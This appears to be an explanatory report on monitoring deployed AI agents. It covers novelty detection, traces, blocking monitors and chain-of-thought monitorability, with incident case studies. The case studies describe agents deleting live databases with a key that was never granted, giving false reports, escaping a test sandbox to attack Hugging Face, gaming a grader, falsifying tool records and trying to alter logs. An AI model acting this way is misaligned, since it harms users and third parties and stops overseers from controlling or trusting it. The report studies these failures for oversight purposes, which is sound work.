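One common score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input lies from the average of familiar examples, allowing for how their features vary together:

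d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the input's list of features, μ is their average and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose the number of records in a request and its size in bytes have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, d is about 2.1. If the number of records is two standard deviations above average and the size is two below, d is about 8.9. The individual values are equally unusual in both cases, but a request with many records is much less likely to be small than large.

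Another score is the model's confidence, measured as the highest probability a classifier assigns to any of its labels. If this score is low, the software flags the input as unfamiliar.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither distance scores nor confidence scores measure whether an input comes from a new distribution. Distance scores measure whether the model's representation of the input is unusual, and confidence scores measure how strongly the model favours one known label over the others. A model trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck.

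In one experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with a score of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. In a larger comparison of 14 models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

The paper also examines the usual remedies. Larger models trained on more data do better, but even the largest model tested could not fully separate familiar images from similar unfamiliar ones. Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps if the unfamiliar inputs the model meets later resemble those examples. But it can also make the model worse at inputs it should handle. In the paper's tests, it lowered accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10%.

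Detection also has theoretical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that, under several sets of conditions, no algorithm that trains only on familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector as it receives more of them. Their work develops a theory that Fang and others introduced in 2022. For example, two companies might have identical records of past invoices, but one will soon receive genuine invoices in a new layout, and the other will receive forgeries in the old one. An algorithm that sees only the past records must build the same detector for both.

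Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the earlier results are too pessimistic because they require one amount of data to be enough for every problem of a given type. If the amount can vary from problem to problem, detection becomes possible in several of the cases the earlier results ruled out. But an owner may not know which problem they face, and so may not know when they have enough data.

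The invoices also show the main difficulty with all novelty detectors, because the new layout is harmless and the familiar one is dangerous. In Patil's scenario, the anomaly score also looked ordinary. A detector could have flagged the missing data instead, but many nights with missing data probably pass without harm.

*Failing Loudly* found a harmless shift in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes tilt slightly further right in the training set than in the test set. To judge whether a shift is harmful, it proposes having people label the examples that look most unlike the old data and checking the model's accuracy on them. An agent's owner could likewise use novelty to choose which runs to review, instead of treating it as proof of failure. For changes in tools, *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) has a benchmark that includes harmless edits, so a detector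 that flags every edit will score badly.

### Three bugs that routine evaluations missed

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what happened:

- **5 August:** A routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs.
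- **25 and 26 August:** New deployments introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or caused obvious errors in code. The other sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.
- **29 August:** A routine change in how the company spread work between servers increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
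- **2 to 16 September:** Engineers reversed the faulty changes and corrected the routing on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud. The correction was still reaching Amazon's service when the company published its account.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so some users had much worse service than average. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

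Users had begun complaining in early August, but the company could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms.

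An overall average can easily hide such a problem. Suppose 5% of answers normally fail, but 15% fail when the request is misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 5.08%, and detecting that would take about 460,000 labelled answers under the same test as before. If 16% are misrouted, it would take about 1,300. If engineers looked only at answers from the wrong type of server, about 45 would be enough. Li found a similar effect in an experiment where quality fell in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild decline, but one that tracked each topic separately did.

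In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and added tests for unexpected characters. It also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, to catch errors such as the misrouting, and to build better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

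## Observability: what records of live agents show

When a monitor raises an alarm or a customer complains, an engineer needs to find out what the agent did. Software can store the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results of each run in a record called a trace. Companies also study large collections of traces to learn how people use agents and what goes wrong.

### What a trace contains

A trace consists of spans, each describing one operation. A span has a name, start and end times, labelled values and the identifier of the span that started it. These identifiers let an engineer display the run as a tree, with the whole task at the top and each model call and tool call below it.

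OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names so that software from different companies can read the same trace. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model call's span name consists of the operation and the model. Honeycomb, which sells observability software, lists similar patterns for other operations, such as "invoke_agent" for a whole run and "execute_tool" for a tool call.

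The table shows what the rollback agent's trace might contain. The score, the cluster and the time of the rollback come from Patil's sample log in VentureBeat, and the other details are invented.

| Span | Start | Length | Stored content |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent observability-agent | 02:47:09.0 | 5.7 s | The task and the final report of success |
| – execute_tool telemetry_feed | 02:47:09.1 | 0.4 s | An anomaly score of 0.87 |
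| – chat, first model call | 02:47:09.6 | 3.7 s | The agent's instructions, the score, and the reasoning that it exceeds the threshold |
| – execute_tool rollback_service | 02:47:13.4 | 0.2 s | A request to roll back production cluster 3, and the reply accepting it |
| – chat, second model call | 02:47:13.7 | 0.9 s | The text of the report |

An engineer could see from this trace that the agent acted on a single reading, but would have to notice without help that it has no span for checking the job schedule or calling a person. Patil's log records some omissions explicitly. One field shows that the agent didn't escalate, and another, "context_completeness", is set to 0.62.

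The article gives no method for calculating completeness. The simplest would be to divide the number of inputs that arrived by the number expected, so 31 readings out of 50 would give 0.62. Someone would have to list the expected inputs in advance. If the job schedule wasn't on that list, the agent could score 1.0 on the night of the batch job without having the schedule it needed.

Some fields also can't be filled in when the agent acts. Patil's log entry for the rollback includes the intent deviation score of 0.78, which depends partly on whether the agent's report of success was true. The software could calculate that part only after the cluster had been checked.

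Traces also differ in how much text they contain. Greptime (2026) explains that the conventions let developers store messages in the span itself or in a separate event. An earlier design created an event for every message, which made long conversations hard to search. If an owner left the text out for privacy, the trace would show that the agent called the rollback service but not why.

The conventions were still under development in April 2026, and each release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part that covers AI. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field that identifies the model's supplier. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, software that already uses version 1.36 or earlier should keep doing so by default. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss the other agent's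 records.

### Recording an action and stopping it

Software usually sends a span to storage after the operation finishes. In the example, the rollback span would arrive after the service had accepted the request. An engineer alerted a minute later would find the rollback already under way. The trace could still help the engineer find the cause and shorten the outage.

Preventing the outage would require a check between the agent's decision and the tool call. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes such blocking monitors as a core approach to overseeing agents. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

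Such a check also delays correct actions. Suppose one rollback in 100 is a mistake that causes a four-hour outage, and a minute's delay in fixing a real fault does as much harm as a minute of outage. Even if the reviewer catches every mistake, reviewing every rollback is worthwhile only if the average wait is below about 2.4 minutes. A second model could meet that limit, but an engineer woken at night probably couldn't. The owner might have a model check every rollback and wake an engineer only for the doubtful ones.

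### What a million tool calls show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that thousands of customers had built on the company's models. The researchers couldn't reliably link these calls into complete runs. The second comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where they could follow whole sessions. Because of privacy restrictions, Claude classified the records instead of the researchers reading them. It also rated each tool call in the first sample from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy.

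About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Many of those were probably harmless, since the category includes sending an email to a customer.

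The study measures how risky agents' calls were, so it doesn't show whether the agents misbehaved. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved building code to steal access keys and disguising it as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes that many of these calls were security tests, but it couldn't tell a test from a real attack using only the context of a single call. It also couldn't determine whether the financial trades that agents ordered took place.

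Two features of the method make unusual failures especially hard to find. To protect privacy, the analysis excludes groups with too few calls or customers, so a strange failure at one company would not appear in the results. The analysis also samples calls rather than tasks, so any given call in the sample is 100 times as likely to come from a coding task with 200 calls as from a server alert with two. This is partly why software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

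The Claude Code records show more about how people supervise an agent. The median turn, the stretch of work before the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

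Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more corrections. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. This is encouraging evidence that the agent escalates in real work, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Checking this would require reading runs where it carried on and judging whether it should have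 asked.

Users' interruptions roughly indicate errors. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, users interrupted for this reason in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. Some of those turns contained no mistake by the agent, and the figure excludes every mistake the user didn't notice.

The mix of users can also change. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex work. These users may notice fewer faults in the code, so if they rarely interrupt the agent, that would be weaker evidence that it was working well.

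Human supervision also affects what the records contain. On the company's public service, a person was involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for highly complex ones. If an engineer rejects a dangerous command, the record includes the rejection but not the damage the command would have done. Removing the approval step because past runs caused little harm therefore creates a distribution shift, and the old records can't show how the agent will behave without that step.

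### Searching for misbehaviour

A company can also search its records for particular kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring internal use. The first layer uses probes to check the model's internal activations for signs of trouble. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and people respond to what the system finds.

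Checking runs in stages makes rare misbehaviour easier to find. Suppose 100 runs in a million contain serious misbehaviour. A fast first check catches 95 of them but also flags 2% of the good runs, so fewer than one in 200 of its alerts are correct. A slower second check, applied only to those alerts, catches 90% of the remaining bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. That leaves about 86 bad runs and 200 good ones, so about 30% of the alerts that reach a person are correct. This assumes the second check is as accurate on runs the first one flagged as on other runs, which may be false if the same features cause errors in both.

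The company would then know of 86 of the 100 bad runs. Reading a random sample of the remaining runs could reveal some of the other 14, but the sample would have to be very large because they are scattered among nearly a million runs.

OpenAI audits current traffic and also tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents can be used to check whether the monitors would catch a known problem again, while audits, like the audit step in deployment simulation, can also find new problems.

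### Reading an agent's reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence includes the system's actions and outputs, and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting or answering.

An agent's reasoning can reveal problems that its actions don't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors did far worse with only actions and final outputs than with the chain of thought. Monitoring also improved when models reasoned longer. The rollback agent's tool call was within its permissions and might have looked routine, but the agent's reasoning showed that it had considered only whether the score exceeded the threshold.

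This kind of monitoring works less well if a model can solve a problem without writing down the steps. The institute's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that oversight could become harder. By December, the institute's tests showed that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected.

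A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the December results. The researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take the student about six minutes.

An engineer might need only a few minutes to decide whether a high anomaly score justifies a rollback, so an agent might make a similar decision without leaving any useful reasoning in its trace. Math problems test this only indirectly because they contain all the information needed to solve them, whereas an agent often has to look up information, and each lookup leaves a tool call that a monitor can read.

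Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, but they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and did not report how often it happens in ordinary use. In separate tests by OpenAI, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

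In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied what makes models better at reasoning without writing and what gives them more control over what they write. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training were better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically assigns the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give models more control over what they wrote.

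Developers use these methods to make models more capable, so they can't easily avoid the side effects. Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent, but they call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can reason without writing may still write down its reasoning on most tasks, so the results are stronger evidence about what models can do than about how often agents escape notice.

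An agent's owner often can't read its full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the tokens used, while several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. An OpenTelemetry trace might therefore show that a model used 900 reasoning tokens before a rollback but contain none of the text. A summary might help, but it could leave out the sentence that would have alerted the owner.

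Agents may also interfere with the records. OpenAI has reported that some agents tried to alter their own logs, according to 凤凰网科技. The independent evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully falsified its reasoning. An owner can reduce this risk by storing traces where the agent has no permission to change them.

### Practical gaps in monitoring

Many companies have more basic problems with their records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, collects such problems from three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. Workshop participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report is a good guide to the difficulties practitioners face, but it doesn't measure how common each one is.

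Logs are hard to combine because they are scattered across different systems. The rollback agent's trace might be in one database, the job schedule in another and the rollback service's records with a supplier. If the supplier's software doesn't pass on the trace's identifier, an engineer has to match the records by time. With several agents, communication delays also make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

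Even a complete trace may not show whether the work was correct. The rollback service accepted the request without error, so the software could mark the tool call as successful. Rao and colleagues found that reliable labels for live work are often late, expensive or unavailable. Workshop participants also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far an agent could depart from them before someone had to review its work.

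Detailed records can also expose private information. An agent's tool calls may contain customers' names, medical details or confidential documents, and a supplier may have promised not to share them. Removing names isn't always enough, because timestamps and descriptions of what an agent did could still identify its user. By contrast, an employer may have no record of the work employees do with AI services through personal accounts.

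The computation required limits how thoroughly a company can monitor long tasks. If each step of a 50-step run adds 1,000 tokens to the trace, a reviewer that reads the finished trace once processes 50,000 tokens. A blocking monitor that rereads the whole history before every step processes about 1.3 million, roughly 25 times as many. Storing the monitor's earlier calculations would reduce the computation. Reading only the latest step would reduce it further, but the monitor could then miss a plan spread over several steps.

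Someone also has to respond to what the monitors find. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was when an anomaly appeared. Another asked how to track out-of-distribution behaviour using identifiers that show which agent acted. An identifier can help an engineer find all the rollback agent's past runs, but the engineer still has to work out what was different that night. If the trace included the job schedule, the team could reproduce the conditions in a later test. Otherwise, they would have to recover the schedule from another system, if that system had kept it.

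## Incident reports

Some failures of deployed agents become public because someone who lost data describes them, employees talk to a journalist, or a regulator asks for figures. The five cases below happened, unlike Patil's rollback story, which is hypothetical. The companies involved do not dispute the main events, and the disagreements are mostly about causes.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that after nine days of building an app with it, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). SFist (2025) reported that the agent also produced false reports and made-up user data, and told Lemkin the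 database could not be recovered.

The freeze came after nine days in which the agent's job had been to make changes. It was an instruction, and the agent could evidently still alter the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that restores an earlier version of an app and its data. Replit did recover the data, but Lemkin had seemed to believe the agent's false claim, which could have made the loss a lasting one. Lemkin blamed the tool for ignoring orders. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* also warned that people who build software with coding agents may overestimate what the agents can do.

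A similar deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. PocketOS sells booking software to car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, found a key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live database.

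The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, the database's host, then recovered the missing data, which Crane announced on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which confirms the deletion and the key. Crane had created the key to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older route the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

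The two accounts differ on some points. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but the process for creating a key didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says Railway also kept copies elsewhere, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable.

In both cases, a copy of the data limited the damage, and the agent did nothing to help. A backup that the agent can't delete keeps the harm from a single mistake (u in Ross and colleagues' bound) small, however poor the agent's judgement is.

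When Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. The agent wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question, so it may not describe what led the agent to act. The same is true of the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked". Any reasoning the agents wrote before acting would be better evidence.

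A tester could check the PocketOS agent's explanation with a paired test in which one version of the documentation states that the volume also serves live customers. If the agent read this and still deleted the volume, a wrong guess would not fully explain the deletion. If the agent never opened the documentation, the tester would learn that it skips this check.

Crane reports that Railway's chief executive responded to the news with "We have evals for this". Railway continuously tests its own agent, which holds destructive changes for a person to review. The chief executive may have meant those tests, but they covered a different agent using a different route to the data.

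### Access settings or agent behaviour

In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for Amazon's cloud customers stopped working for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to employees, the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and the engineers did not need the usual approval from a second person.

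Amazon calls the event a user error caused by a misconfigured access role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption was limited to one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, did not affect customers' computing or storage, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. A senior employee told the newspaper that such outages were "entirely foreseeable".

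These explanations are compatible. The deletion would not have happened if the role had been narrower, or if the agent had found a less drastic repair or asked first. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a company should be expected to fix the role or the agent. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, could catch a bad decision by either a person or an agent, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

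Amazon's comparison with other tools shows that a person could have made the same mistake, but the frequency of such mistakes also matters. Suppose an engineer needlessly deletes a live environment once in 100,000 changes, and an agent does so once in 1,000. The same loose permission would then cause 100 times as many outages per change with the agent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that doesn't mean it had measured both rates.

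The newspaper also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon told the newspaper that user error caused both incidents and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing cloud service. In its own statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false". Both responses could be true if the earlier incident affected only an internal system.

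The Kiro case is weak evidence about distribution shift. Neither account identifies the fault the agent was trying to fix, so outsiders can't tell whether it faced an unfamiliar situation or made a poor choice in a common one. The clearest departure from normal practice was in the controls around the agent. The PocketOS dispute is similar, except that the agent there also searched for a key that nobody had given it for the task.

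### When a whole fleet asks for help

Driverless taxis, like coding agents, take long series of actions without supervision and ask a person when in doubt. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

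The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, which Waymo acknowledges led to a backlog. Some cars waited where they were and added to the congestion. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said at a hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped well early in the blackout, before the requests overloaded the system.

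*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects, using the city's records and figures that Waymo supplied. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually continued without anyone retrieving it. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

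City dispatchers also had trouble getting help. They called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from cars. The hotline therefore failed when dispatchers most needed it to report blocked streets. They had already had trouble with it in June 2025, when they made five calls during another emergency and got no effective response.

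Escalation can fail even if every car follows its design. Suppose 800 cars share a team that can answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day, each moving car sends one request every four hours, so the team gets about 200 requests an hour and answers almost immediately. In a blackout, each moving car sends one request an hour. The queue grows until only 600 cars are moving, because those cars produce requests as fast as the team can answer them. The other 200 are stopped, and each waits about 20 minutes for an answer. If each moving car sends two requests an hour, only 300 are moving, and the other 500 each wait about 50 minutes.

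A test of one car would not reveal any of this, because the team would answer it at once. Normal staffing works because cars usually need help at different times, but a city-wide power cut makes them all need it at once. Stopping to ask is also much safer for one car on a quiet street than for hundreds of cars on ambulance routes. A company with thousands of software agents could have the same problem if a supplier changed a tool and the agents all asked for approval within a few minutes.

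Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but the company declined to tell the city how many it has for each car. Its detailed data on stoppages is also confidential, so outsiders can't work out how many of the 1,593 stoppages involved a car waiting for a remote assistant's answer rather than one stuck in traffic.

Waymo finally limited the disruption by suspending the service, and city staff helped by moving some of the cars themselves. Waymo says it suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., so the suspension took time to help. Waymo says that, out of caution, it kept its confirmation checks from an earlier stage of deployment, and that it is adapting them to its larger fleet. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can act more decisively. That should shorten the queue,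 but Waymo will have to rely more on each car's own decisions.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some cars were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered, and a system that treats each car separately may not find the right order. Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. The city agrees that companies should have to plan for such events and rehearse them with its emergency services.

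### Agents that attacked another company during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them without some of the safeguards used in its products, to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

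In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

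Many of the agents had tasks that, unintentionally, were impossible to complete in the way the instructions required. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join in.

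The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already found a way to produce answers without doing the tasks properly, but they believed a grader would read their records and disqualify them. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it. This appeared to be the main motive for about 60 of them, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. In fact, OpenAI's grader didn't check the agents' records, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

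Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person. But none alerted a human, and the investigators' scan found only three to six that considered it. Some of those decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. OpenAI describes the tasks as lacking "a safe exit". Rerunning the test with a working way to report an impossible task would show how much that omission mattered.

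The agents behaved like those in Vaid's experiments with faulty programming tests, where agents copied one another's cheats, but it is harder to say how far a distribution shift was responsible. OpenAI's technical report argues that the improvised message board took the agents outside their training conditions, in which they worked together through an approved tool. But it also describes agents using improvised channels during training, from May onwards, and sometimes being rewarded for it. Sharing data without permission became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The agents had therefore probably practised parts of the collaboration, although its scale was new.

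### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several opportunities to notice the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What people or software noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who dealt with the July alert did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an evaluation | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
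| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brought down a shared service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials | Staff began stopping the runs, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Security monitoring was therefore running, and the June alert came about two weeks before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work, so it did not cover research runs like these. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also says it used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour when it reviewed old records. If the current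 system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is little evidence that it would catch other kinds of incident.

The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended their runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI still didn't know its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's research systems, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to part of those systems.

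OpenAI blames the agents' training and gaps in its safeguards. It lists four patterns of behaviour: exploiting flaws in scoring, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Forlini concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate and notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

### What the investigators could check

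Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, where the record of a tool call did not match what the agent had done. All the examples they found were small, obvious trials, apparently in preparation for deceiving the automated grader. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and showed no apparent tendency to falsify their written reasoning. Some also tried to delete or change earlier records. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, but they can't rule out that some did, and more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

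The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. On the first visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for a broader set and estimate that the agents in the final set were responsible for over 95% of the relevant messages.

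The investigation also had important limits. The investigators couldn't run the research model that had done most of the damage, and they could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them directly. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat, and the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information on those subjects. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

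The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI but accepted no payment. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. They checked samples by hand but had to trust much of its analysis.

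Before this investigation, METR had argued that investigators of serious incidents should be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With that access, the investigators could have recreated the impossible tasks and identified which conditions led to an attack.

### How far incident reports can be trusted

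One confirmed incident proves that a failure is possible. It can also reveal a condition that testers had not thought of, such as a forgotten key near a routine task or hundreds of cars requesting help at once. Testers can then add that condition to their tests, though an agent that passes may still fail under other conditions they have not foreseen.

Incident reports don't give a failure rate, because they rarely include the number of times that nothing went wrong. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The rate of known incidents would be a thousand times higher if those agents had done a million tasks than if they had done a billion, and either rate would leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

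Even when a failure happens in public, most of it can go unrecorded. San Francisco's transport agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars during the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages. Some reports involved several cars, and many stoppages were probably too short for anyone to report, but the city's records still greatly understated the number of stoppages. Waymo at first resisted giving its figure to the state regulator.

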